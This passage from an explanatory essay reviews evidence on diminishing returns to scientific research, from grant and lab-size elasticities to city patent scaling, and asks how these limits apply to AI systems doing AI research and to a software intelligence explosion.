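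Park and his two co-authors also point to other research. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which all three co-wrote, lists 105 studies and reports that a large majority found a decline. Many of these studies use the same index and overlapping databases, so they could share the same errors. The studies that don't use citation data are more informative. One of them, by Bowen and colleagues, analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. The list also includes exceptions, such as fetal surgery and AI research after 2014, where disruptiveness increased.

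A 2026 study in *Research Policy* by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors found that a high disruption score in the social sciences usually does not indicate a breakthrough. As *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises the study, the score often reflects missing citations, new names for old ideas, or subfields that ignore each other.

The total number of disruptive papers matters more for scaling than the average score. A 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues include in their list, covers 41 million papers. The share with a disruption index above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If the index is a fair measure, the scientific workforce grew much larger but produced major departures from earlier work at about the same rate. That would fit a low λ, strong depletion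 or both.

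## Returns to funding and to larger communities

A government that doubles its research budget can double every laboratory's grant or fund twice as many laboratories, and the returns can be very different. A single laboratory may soon run out of good uses for extra money because its leader has limited time, even if twice as many laboratories would achieve twice as much. Conversely, a laboratory that doubles its staff may publish twice as many results by beating its rivals to them, which adds little to the field as a whole. Studies of individual laboratories therefore can't show by themselves how a field responds to a larger budget.

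### Larger grants and larger laboratories

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 researchers at Canadian universities who received grants from the country's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council in 2002. They assumed that a researcher's impact is proportional to the size of the grant raised to the power b, so b is the elasticity of impact with respect to funding.

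| Impact of papers from 2003–2006 | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

An elasticity of 0.40 means that an animal biologist with twice the grant publishes 1.32 times as many papers. But five of the twelve elasticity estimates, including all three for total citations, are not statistically distinguishable from 1. Grant size explains at most 28% of the differences between researchers.

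Fortin and Currie conclude that many small grants are better than a few big ones. They estimate that the best paper of a researcher with twice the average grant will receive 58% more citations than the best paper of a researcher with an average grant. But the same money would fund two researchers with average grants, and the more cited of their two best papers usually does better than the better-funded researcher's best paper, which received 14% fewer citations.

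Larger grants tend to go to people whom reviewers already rate highly, so the effect of the money itself may be even smaller than the elasticities in the table. Fortin and Currie followed the same researchers into the next four years and found that those whose grants had increased did not publish more on average. Some grants are larger only because the research is expensive, which would make the elasticities too low, but Fortin and Currie think this matters little for the Canadian council's grants.

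The low figure for animal biology may reflect small grants more than large ones. Researchers with less than about $25,000 a year published roughly the same amount regardless of their funding. Above that level, the elasticity was 0.98, and the corresponding figure for chemistry was 1.12. Fortin and Currie chose these thresholds by looking at the graphs, so the figures are rough, but they show no sign of diminishing returns to large grants.

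*Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) found a similar pattern for staff. The researchers asked the heads of 398 British life science laboratories how many people worked for them. The average group had 7.3 members, including the head, and had published 22 papers in the previous five years. The elasticity of papers with respect to group size was 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 1.5 times as many papers.

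This sounds as if large groups become inefficient. But when Cook and colleagues fitted the numbers directly instead of their logarithms, a straight line described them as well as a curve did:

**papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (group members other than the head)**

The formula gives these results.

| People in the group | Papers in five years | Papers per person | Papers added by one more person |
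|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 27.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 46.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The twentieth member of a laboratory adds as much output as the second, but output per person falls steeply as the group grows. The head contributes as much as five other people, and a larger group spreads that contribution over more members. Cook and colleagues recommend hiring more heads of laboratories unless other staff cost less than a fifth as much, but warn that this would probably lower the average quality of heads.

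Their data have two weaknesses. The group sizes are from a single day but the papers are from the five years before, so a group that had just expanded would look unproductive. The papers had 9.3 authors on average, so some of the 10.1 papers credited to the head may be mainly the work of other groups. The second problem seems minor, since the elasticity was almost the same for papers on which the head was first or last author.

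### More money for a research area

The return on a larger budget for a whole area of science is harder to measure, because governments often give more money to areas that already look promising. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) found a way around this problem for funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Specialist committees rank NIH grant applications. Each institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then funds the applications assigned to it in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so a research area should win about half of its applications near the cutoff. If it has ten and wins eight, it receives three more grants than expected, for reasons that have little to do with its promise. Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls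 to estimate the effect of funding. As a check, they confirmed that a windfall in one year did not predict an area's funding in the year before or after.

Azoulay and colleagues estimate that an additional $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private firms, or about one for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 5.3. More than half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding concerned a different disease from the one the money was meant for. For example, a cancer institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that also helps researchers who work on tissue regeneration.

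Whether 2.7 patents for an additional $10 million is a diminishing return depends on the comparison. The average area received $41 million and had 24.8 related patents, or 6.1 for every $10 million. The additional money brought 44% as many patents per dollar as the average, which is an elasticity of 0.44. But firms would have obtained many of those patents without any NIH funding, so 6.1 overstates how many patents an average $10 million produced.

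Patents that directly cite NIH-funded research are a fairer comparison. On average, there were 3.2 such patents for every $10 million of funding, and an additional $10 million produced 2.3 more, an elasticity of 0.72. Given the uncertainty, this result is compatible with returns that do not diminish.

Some decline in returns is likely even if no two projects overlap, because a larger budget pays for applications that reviewers ranked lower. Scores did not predict results among applications close to the cutoff. But Azoulay and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Li and Agha, which found that better scores predicted better results across all funded grants.

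These estimates describe what happens when one area receives more money than others. If the NIH doubled its whole budget, every area would compete for the same scientists and equipment, and part of the money might go to higher salaries and prices. Adams and Griliches (1996) noted in *Measuring Science* that the cost of academic research in the United States was rising faster than the cost of industrial research and much faster than prices in general.

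### Diminishing returns at one university, constant returns overall

In *Research Productivity in a System of Universities* (1996), Adams and Griliches compared American universities' spending with their papers and citations in eight fields during the 1980s. Across the whole university system, papers and citations grew about as fast as spending in every field except mathematics and agriculture, which deviated in opposite directions. But among leading universities, they found diminishing returns in nearly every field. In *Measuring Science*, they estimated the elasticity for a single university at about 0.5 for papers and 0.6 for citations.

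Both results can be true if universities benefit from each other's research. Economists call such benefits spillovers. The émigré chemists who drew American inventors into new problems are one example. Suppose a university's output depends equally on its own research and on that of the whole system:

**output = (own research)^0.5 × (research in the whole system)^0.5**

If every university doubles its research, each one's output rises by a factor of 2^0.5 × 2^0.5 = 2, so returns are constant for the system. If only one of a hundred equal universities doubles its research, research in the whole system rises by 1% and that university's output rises by 42%. The other 99 each gain about 0.5%, which adds up to 49% of one university's output. The total gain is 91% of one university's output, and more than half of it occurs at the other universities. A study that compares universities in the same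 year would find an elasticity of 0.5, because the spillovers reach all of them and so don't show up in the comparison.

Adams and Griliches's second explanation is that spending data are less accurate for single universities. Administrators may assign money to the wrong field, for example. If errors caused half of the variation in recorded spending, a true elasticity of 1 would appear as 0.5 even without spillovers. Such errors do seem to explain some of the gap. When Adams and Griliches used the number of scientists and engineers instead of spending, the elasticity rose from 0.5 to 0.8 for papers and from 0.6 to 0.9 for citations, although it fell again when they allowed for lasting differences between universities.

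Adams found separate evidence for spillovers in a study of 200 leading American firms between 1981 and 1999. Most of the returns to scale in industrial science came from knowledge produced outside the firm, especially in universities. This knowledge mattered more for whole industries than for single firms, as the spillover explanation predicts.

The finding of constant returns for the whole system is uncertain because it depends on the choice of database. Official figures on published papers implied sharply diminishing returns, and Adams and Griliches found constant returns only when they switched to a database that covered an expanding set of publications. If a database adds journals every year, the number of papers in it grows even if scientists write no more than before. Paper counts also tend to track the number of scientists, so constant returns in papers are only weak evidence of constant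 returns in knowledge.

Other studies of universities have reached different conclusions. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviewed 51 studies. Of the 13 that reached a single conclusion about universities or research institutes, nine reported increasing returns, compared with only three of the 12 that reached one about research teams. Large institutions may benefit from sharing expensive equipment, and a comparison of small teams would not capture that benefit.

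### Which scientists receive the money

The return on a larger budget also depends on who spends it. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used survey answers rather than paper counts to estimate how much scientists differ in productivity. The survey asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. A professor who would give up more salary for the same funding presumably expects to achieve more with it. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding.

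Within broad fields, professors at the 90th percentile were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. The ratio was still about 29 within narrower fields after adjusting for other differences. If two professors with the same money, time and kind of research differed this much, the more productive one would achieve about 29 times as much with an extra dollar.

More productive professors already tend to have more money and time, but Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that allocating the same resources better could raise scientific output by about 160%. They also say that raising budgets by about 40% would achieve the same gain without reallocation. These figures are hard to reconcile because the model assumes that a researcher has to double both funding and research time to double output. A 40% increase in funding should therefore not raise output by 160% unless researchers also spend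 far more time on research.

Even the estimated differences in productivity may be too large. The survey measures what professors believe about themselves, so a confident professor looks more productive than an equally productive but modest one. Careless answers to hypothetical questions also make people appear to differ more than they do. Bertolotti and colleagues describe their estimates as plausible upper bounds.

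Their results seem to favour concentrating money on the best scientists, while Fortin and Currie recommend spreading it widely. But concentrating money helps only if the funder can identify the most productive scientists. Bertolotti and colleagues find that the gap between what professors have and what they should have is often hard to predict. The Canadian reviewers had the same difficulty, since the researchers whose grants they increased did not publish more afterwards.

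Poor allocation can also make returns seem to diminish when they do not. *The Growing Allocative Inefficiency of the U.S. Higher Education Sector* (Adams and Clemmons, 2006) found that research productivity grew faster within American universities than in the sector as a whole, because a growing share of research took place at universities where productivity was growing more slowly. Sector-wide totals therefore understate what typical universities achieved with additional resources.

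### Inventors in large cities

Cities provide the best-known evidence that larger communities produce more new ideas per person. *Invention in the city* (Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky, 2007) compared patents and population in 331 American metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2001. The number of patents scaled with population to the power 1.29, so a city with twice the population had about 2.4 times as many patents.

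Bettencourt and colleagues found that larger cities produce more patents per person mainly because a larger share of their residents are inventors. The number of inventors grew as population to the power 1.24, which accounts for almost the whole effect. Patents per inventor hardly changed with city size, so there was little sign that inventors achieve more when they have more colleagues nearby. Inventors in cities where more of them worked together did not produce disproportionately more patents either.

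Large cities therefore have more patents per resident mainly because a larger share of their residents are inventors. An inventor who moves from Oregon to Philadelphia and obtains as many patents there as before raises Philadelphia's total without raising the country's. An exponent above 1 for city population therefore isn't evidence that doubling a country's inventors would more than double its inventions.

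Across cities, the elasticity of patents with respect to inventors was 0.98, which suggests that inventors in the same city do little to reduce each other's output. But inventors also compete and share ideas with people in other cities, and a comparison between cities misses effects that are equal in all of them. Between 1980 and 2000, the average number of inventors per city rose 3.3-fold, but the average number of patents rose only 2.5-fold. Part of the difference comes from the growth of teams.

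Statisticians have questioned whether the exponent for population is above 1. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, argues that scaling laws for cities look convincing largely because researchers compare city totals. Almost any total is higher in a city with ten times as many people, so population will predict the total well even if it predicts the amount per person poorly. Shalizi recommends comparing amounts per person, and attributes large cities' remaining productivity advantage to their specialised service industries.

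Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, criticised the usual method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms. It excludes cities with no patents, because zero has no logarithm, and it assumes that cities of all sizes vary equally around the line. They tried five statistical models on data from the United Kingdom and from large cities in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They found support for proportional growth in patents with four of the models for the United Kingdom and three for the OECD.

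The result also depends on how a city is defined. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) found that patents in England and Wales grew faster than population when the comparison included every town with at least 10,000 people, but could not rule out proportional growth when the minimum was 50,000. *Tomography of scaling* (2019) still found faster than proportional growth in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom.

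The American result therefore may not apply elsewhere. This criticism has little effect on the comparison of inventors, because Bettencourt and colleagues measured patents per inventor, a rate of the kind Shalizi recommends, and found almost no relationship with city size.

### Population and technology over the long run

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, applied a similar idea to the whole of human history. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, a population twice as large should produce twice as many, and everyone can use each one. In the simplest version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. This is the idea production function with a λ of 1, a β of 0, and the whole population in place of researchers.

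Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that technology limits population. When farming improves, the same land feeds more people, and population grows until incomes are back at their old level. Population then grows at the same rate as technology or at a fixed multiple of it, which gives

**growth rate of population = k × population**

where k is a constant. Under this equation, each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 2,000 years, the second takes 1,000 and the third 500. Ordinary exponential growth would take the same time for every doubling.

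Kremer found that the growth rate of world population was roughly proportional to its size over most of history, as the equation predicts. That would mean larger populations made up for any depletion of easy discoveries. The pattern ended in the twentieth century, when the growth rate fell even though population was still rising.

The estimates of early population have since been disputed. Nobody took a census of the ancient world, so Kremer had to combine estimates from several sources. Errors in these estimates can greatly change the growth rates. Suppose historians estimate that a population grew from 4 million to 5 million over 5,000 years, which is 0.0045% a year. If the population actually started at 2 million, the growth rate was 0.018%, or four times as high.

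Even with errors of this size, population clearly grew far more slowly in ancient times than in the twentieth century. It is much less clear whether growth sped up steadily as population increased, as Kremer's theory requires, or in a few jumps, for example after the spread of farming and industry. A few jumps would also produce a strong correlation between population and its growth rate, but a larger population need not have caused them.

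In a second test, which does not depend on the shape of the curve, Kremer compared societies that had no contact with each other and found that those with larger initial populations went on to advance faster. We would expect this if more people have more ideas. But there were few such societies, and the larger ones usually also had more land and more kinds of plants and animals, which could have helped them both support more people and develop better technology.

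### Average and marginal returns

An elasticity is the marginal return (what one more unit of input adds) divided by the average return. The average British laboratory produces about 3 papers per member over five years, but one more member adds 1.9. NIH funding produces an average of 3.2 patents citing the funded research per $10 million, but another $10 million adds 2.3.

In most of these studies the marginal return is lower than the average, but often for reasons other than duplicated work. Adding a member to a laboratory does not add a second laboratory head, a larger budget funds lower-ranked applications, and much of what a university discovers benefits other universities. None of these elasticities can therefore be used as an estimate of λ. Spillovers also lower the measured return less when a study covers more of the people who benefit, which may be why Adams and Griliches found an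 elasticity of about 0.5 for a single university and about 1 for the system as a whole.

Funders can easily make mistakes if they compare average output per person instead of the output each additional person adds. In the British data, a group of five publishes 3.5 papers per person and a group of twenty publishes 2.3. But if each additional member adds 1.9 papers in either group, moving staff from large groups to small ones would not increase the total number of papers. Fortin and Currie's case for many small grants similarly depends on the additional grants going to people who can run a productive laboratory.

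Additional funding can be well worth its cost even when its return is below the average. Azoulay and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock market values an additional biopharmaceutical patent at about $11.2 million. At that value, the patents from an additional $10 million of public funding are worth about $30 million to the firms that own them. Azoulay and colleagues regard this as an upper bound, because a patent count may also reflect other things that make a firm valuable. A separate calculation, based on the lifetime sales of new drugs, gives $14 million to $24 million, before subtracting what firms spend to develop and sell the drugs.

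## Which limits carry over to AI researchers

Some sceptics take the record of human science as evidence that AI will not greatly speed up its own development. François Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, gave an early version of this argument, and the AI researcher has defended it since. It has four premises:

1. The resources that society devotes to science have grown exponentially.
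2. Scientific progress has nevertheless been roughly linear.
3. This happened even though science keeps improving its own tools, such as computers and the internet.
4. An AI system that researches AI would be a process of the same kind.

Chollet concludes that such a system would stagnate if its computing resources were fixed. If those resources grew exponentially, it could make linear progress, or faster than linear progress if they grew quickly enough.

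The first premise is fairly well supported. Chollet cites estimates that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then rose roughly tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century.

The second depends on the unit of progress. In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet cites Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries and found no upward trend over time. But a technology whose performance doubles every ten years also makes linear progress if each doubling counts as one step. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He broadly agreed that recent science has advanced linearly, which he blamed on human bureaucracies, but noted that world economic output has grown exponentially.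 So AI systems could improve exponentially even if AI research were "linear" in Chollet's sense.

Chollet supported the argument with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries with random values and costs, and each researcher in turn picks the most valuable set within their budget. The first contributes 801 points on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline, which would require a constant percentage drop, but the second researcher contributes 61% less than the first and the third only 21% less than the second. Some decline was also inevitable because the pool is finite.

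Chollet's model of a self-improving AI has a similar problem. He assumes that each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If the first is worth 100 and each later one is worth half as much as the last, their total can never exceed 200, so the assumption itself puts a ceiling on the AI's speed. Chollet advised readers to treat the model as "something you've read on a random blog", and in the interview he calls his view an intuition rather than a proof.

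He also says in the interview that he thinks society adjusts its spending on science to keep progress linear, because that is what researchers expect. If so, the argument is weaker, because the steady pace partly reflects how much effort people chose to supply. It does not show what would happen if effort suddenly grew much faster, as it could once AI systems do the research.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next great advance in intelligence to come from societies of AI agents instead of a single giant mind. An agent can already copy itself, give the copies different subtasks and recombine their results. The network scientist Petter Holme replied in March 2026, in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, that groups also produce collective stupidity, and that diminishing returns in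 academic science show that collective intelligence "doesn't really scale". He then advised against relying on analogies with human society, including his own.

Diminishing returns don't show that groups of researchers think badly together, because depletion would also slow down a lone genius. They are therefore weaker evidence than Holme suggests.

Chollet's fourth premise is the most doubtful. Science grew mainly by adding people. Their brains worked no faster than those of earlier scientists, and Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell. Applying this record to AI assumes that increasing intelligence has the same effect as adding scientists.

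### What changes when the researchers are copies

Depletion would still affect AI researchers, because nobody can make the same discovery twice. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

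But whether a discovery is easy depends partly on who is looking for it. In an essay republished by Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith suggests that some regularities in nature are too complex for a person to grasp or explain, but that an AI system could still use them. His example is language, which linguists failed to reduce to simple laws before AI models learned to use it fluently. He also mentions that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for 87 years. A problem that many people have failed to solve may therefore be easy for a different kind of researcher. New kinds of researchers could speed up progress for a while, but they too would run out of discoveries that are easy for them.

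Adding copies of one model does not dilute the workforce's average ability. That average could even rise as the workforce grows, because the company can replace every copy when it trains a better model. Dilution would return only if the company chose to run weaker, cheaper models for part of the work.

AI researchers also largely avoid the years of training that human scientists need. Each new scientist has to learn a field from the beginning, as Yudkowsky notes in MIRI's reply, but a company can copy what an AI system knows. The greater benefit is probably that a single AI model can have expert knowledge of many fields, whereas the microprocessor took three specialists.

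Overlap could become worse with AI researchers. Trammell points out that copies of today's models have highly correlated biases, and suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. In the earlier example, ten independent teams, each with a 20% chance of solving a problem, had an 89% chance that at least one would solve it. Suppose instead that an AI model has a blind spot that makes half of such problems impossible for it, and each copy has a 40% chance of solving any of the others. One copy still solves 20% of the problems, but ten copies solve only 50%, and a million copies would do no better.

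Assigning each copy a different problem prevents repeated work, but any blind spot the copies share will remain unless they think differently. Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because they can retrain artificial neural networks far more freely than anyone can change a brain.

Coordination should be easier for AI researchers. According to Trammell, new copies can start with the same knowledge and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without onboarding. In the earlier example, half an hour of coordination a week with each colleague limited the useful size of a team to about 40. If AI agents needed half a minute per colleague, the limit would be about 2,400, and the team would have about 48,000 hours a week for other work instead of 820. A team of 4,800 would again have almost no time left. Trammell similarly expects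 a large one-time improvement when AI takes over research, but not unlimited returns from adding more copies.

### More copies or faster thinking

A company with more computing power could run more copies of its AI researchers, and with faster chips it could also make each copy think faster. The effects are very different when λ is below 1. If there are N times as many copies and each thinks s times as fast, progress speeds up by a factor of

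**s × N^λ**

The exponent λ doesn't apply to speed, because a team that thinks ten times as fast does ten years of work in one year, in the same order and with the same people building on each other's results. If λ is 0.5 and the work never has to wait for anything besides thinking, a hundredfold increase in total thinking gives the following results.

| Copies | Speed of each copy | Speed of progress |
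|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many | unchanged | 10 times |
| 25 times as many | 4 times | 20 times |
| 4 times as many | 25 times | 50 times |
| unchanged | 100 times | 100 times |

Depletion does not change this comparison. Suppose a field advances in equal steps and its present staff would need a century to double its level of technology. A hundred times as many researchers would need ten years, while the present staff thinking a hundred times as fast would need one year.

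The condition that nothing else has to wait is hard to meet, because experiments and training runs take time however fast the researchers think. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times as fast might speed up progress only 50 times. With a λ of 0.5, having a thousand times as many researchers would speed it up about 32 times. If his guess is right, waiting removes most of the advantage that faster thinking has over more researchers.

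Yudkowsky had debated the same distinction with the economist Robin Hanson in December 2008. Hanson argued for relying on theories that many researchers had already tested, and explained that the simplest economic models combine the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Underconstrained Abstractions*, objected that a hundred times as many people achieve far less than the original number working for a hundred times as long. In science, he said, each generation picks the best ideas and builds on them, so more time allows more generations, while more people only improve the best ideas within each generation.

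In the best-attempt model, faster thinking could speed up progress far more than adding researchers. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed, the best of 100 ideas exceeds the average by 2.5 standard deviations and the best of 10,000 by 3.9. Going from 100 researchers to 10,000 would therefore make each generation's step about 1.5 times as large. Researchers who think a hundred times as fast could take a hundred steps in the time one used to take. The gap would be smaller if exceptional ideas were more common than in a normal distribution.

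Hanson conceded that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently from their number, but not that progress would explode, and he continued to object that Yudkowsky's theories were untested. The historical record can't settle the dispute. As Yudkowsky noted the next day, the improvement of computer chips fits two hypotheses equally well. Chips may improve exponentially with calendar time, or with the time researchers experience. Their predictions would differ only if researchers began to think faster.

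### When numbers cannot replace ability

Yudkowsky also distinguished faster minds from better ones. He argued that a chimpanzee cannot do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five. In the idea production function, by contrast, a researcher who is ten times as productive counts as ten researchers.

The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli points out this implication and finds it implausible.

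Whether more researchers can make up for less ability depends on the problem. Suppose a leading researcher has a 50% chance of finding a particular idea within a year, and a first-year student has a chance of one in 10,000. About 6,900 students working independently would together have the same chance as the leading researcher, provided that someone could recognise the right idea among thousands of wrong ones. But if the idea requires an understanding that no first-year student has, no number of them will find it.

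Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky cites this in MIRI's reply as a sign that human minds combine inefficiently. It is some evidence, but it was only one game, and the players had to agree on every move. Research groups can try many approaches separately and keep whichever works, so they should make better use of their numbers than the chess team did.

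Forecasters may still be able to convert small differences in ability into equivalent numbers of researchers. Suppose replacing every researcher with a slightly better one makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and so does tripling the number of researchers. Ten such improvements in ability would then make progress 58 times as fast, equivalent to having 59,000 times as many researchers. That workforce doesn't have to exist for the calculation to work, but each further improvement in ability must help as much as the first.

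Tadepalli's model separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Running more copies of an AI doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. If AI can do more tasks but its efficiency stays the same, the available computing power has to be spread over more tasks. So capability and efficiency both have to improve for AI research to keep accelerating.

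### Marginal returns to intelligence

Greater ability could have its own limits. In 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task and which other factors then become limiting.

Benjamin Jones (2025) modeled this question in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, a research project consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and weak performance on one task holds back the whole project. Jones mainly considers an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5, which means that strength in one task compensates poorly for weakness in another. Based on American and international data, he assumes that machines account for a third of research spending.

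If machines become ten times as productive at the tasks they already do, progress becomes 1.7 times as fast. With machines a hundred times as productive it becomes 2.0 times as fast, and with infinitely productive machines only 2.25 times. In this last case, progress becomes 1.5 times as fast because machine tasks no longer hold back the project, and 1.5 times as fast again because the third of the budget that paid for them can go to human tasks. But that third also pays for microscopes, buildings and materials. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the maximum falls to 1.44 times.

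The limit rises steeply if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, it is

**maximum speed-up = 2.25 / (share of today's human tasks that people still do)²**

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

In this model, a tenfold speed-up is therefore impossible until AI takes over slightly more than half of human researchers' tasks, however well it does the ones it has taken over. Jones expects that share to be highest in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and lower where experiments matter more. The table covers only the immediate speed-up for a given budget, and depletion would reduce later gains.

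The value of σ is uncertain. Jones cites a study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which the median σ was about 0.5. But that study measured how well people on a team can make up for each other's weaknesses, which may differ from how well AI can make up for slow human work. He also argues from experience that computers made statistical calculations enormously faster but did not speed up economics nearly as much.

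This is a serious objection to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent AI could speed up any field without limit. It is weaker against forecasts in which AI automates nearly all research tasks, because Jones's model allows enormous gains in that case. The strength of the objection depends largely on whether more intelligent systems mainly get better at tasks AI already does or also learn to do the rest.

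Chollet has more recently suggested a different limit, which would apply even to tasks that AI does by itself. Smith reports in Asia Times that Chollet regards intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind turns information into useful results. In Chollet's view this efficiency has a maximum, so increasing intelligence is like making a ball rounder, where further improvement eventually hardly matters. Smith adds that even a perfect reasoner cannot extract information that the data do not contain. He quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections, because chance plays too large a part.

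Humans seem to be closer to such a maximum in some tasks than in others. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after playing against itself for three days. Humans were clearly far from the maximum in Go, but a Go program can test any idea immediately by playing another game, and few sciences allow such quick tests.

The limited achievements of very intelligent people, which Chollet also cites, are weak evidence in either direction. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, so we can learn little about much better minds by comparing people. He prefers to compare humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a quarter as large. Hanson objected in 2008 that a fourfold difference in brain size is far from enough to show that returns do not diminish.

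Smith expects AI to bring large gains even if Chollet is right about the maximum, because AI systems can work quickly, handle vast amounts of data and run in as many copies as the available computers allow. Progress would then depend more on adding copies, and therefore on the value of λ.

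## When research output increases the number of researchers

In AI research, better software can let the same computers run more AI researchers, who can then improve the software again. Chemistry lacks this loop, because discovering a better catalyst does not create more chemists. In Kremer's theory of population, a similar loop ran over centuries, as better farming fed more people and more people had more ideas. Forecasters call the AI version a software intelligence explosion if better software keeps accelerating progress while computing hardware stays fixed.

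The idea production function gives a condition for this. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of the level of software, A, lets the hardware run twice as many of them. Research effort S then equals c × A, where c is a constant, so

**growth rate of A = θ × (c × A)^λ × A^(−β) = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)**

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, this explains why Epoch AI's threshold for accelerating progress is r = 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

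| | λ = 0.5, β = 0.3 | λ = 0.9, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.67 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.23 times |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 39 months |
| First ten doublings together | 2.9 years | 15 years |

Evidence that science scales sublinearly can't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, because acceleration also depends on how quickly problems become harder. With a λ of 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, but progress still accelerates if each improvement makes the next only slightly harder. Even with a λ of 0.9, where doubling speeds up progress by 87%, the growing workforce can't keep up if problems become harder quickly enough.

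In the accelerating case, the time per doubling shrinks so fast that the equation implies infinitely many doublings in less than four years. Software cannot become infinitely good, so the equation must stop applying at some point.

Forethought explains the threshold with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first researcher doubles the efficiency of the software after two papers, which makes it possible to run a second researcher. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, so progress slows down. If it takes three papers, they need only six weeks, so progress speeds up. The threshold is four papers, twice as many as the first doubling took, because the two researchers then need the same two months.

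λ alone does not determine whether progress accelerates, but it does affect how sharply. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before when λ is 1, but 93% as long when λ is 0.2.

Progress can also stay very fast for a long time while it slows down. If λ is 0.9 and β is 1.2, a sudden tenfold increase in research effort from automation makes progress about eight times as fast. Software then has to improve a thousandfold before progress falls back to its old speed. Forethought calculates that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold within a year.

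### Estimates of r for software

For the whole American economy, r is far below 1. Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about 0.32, and Epoch AI at 0.25. Most estimates for software are much higher. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for five kinds of software, some as Forethought reports them, and a figure for language models that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI published in 2025.

| Technology | Central estimate of r | Range | Measure of progress |
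|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | computing time for a given strength |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | includes 1 | efficiency of the programs |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | computing power for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | includes 1 | amount of training data |
| Logic problem solvers | 3.5 | includes 1 | efficiency of the programs |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | computing power for training |

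Epoch AI trusts the Stockfish estimate most because it has the best data for that program. For linear programming, image recognition, reinforcement learning and logic solvers, it had only an average rate of progress and a count of people who had published relevant papers. Each of those estimates therefore combines a single data point about progress with assumptions about which values are plausible.

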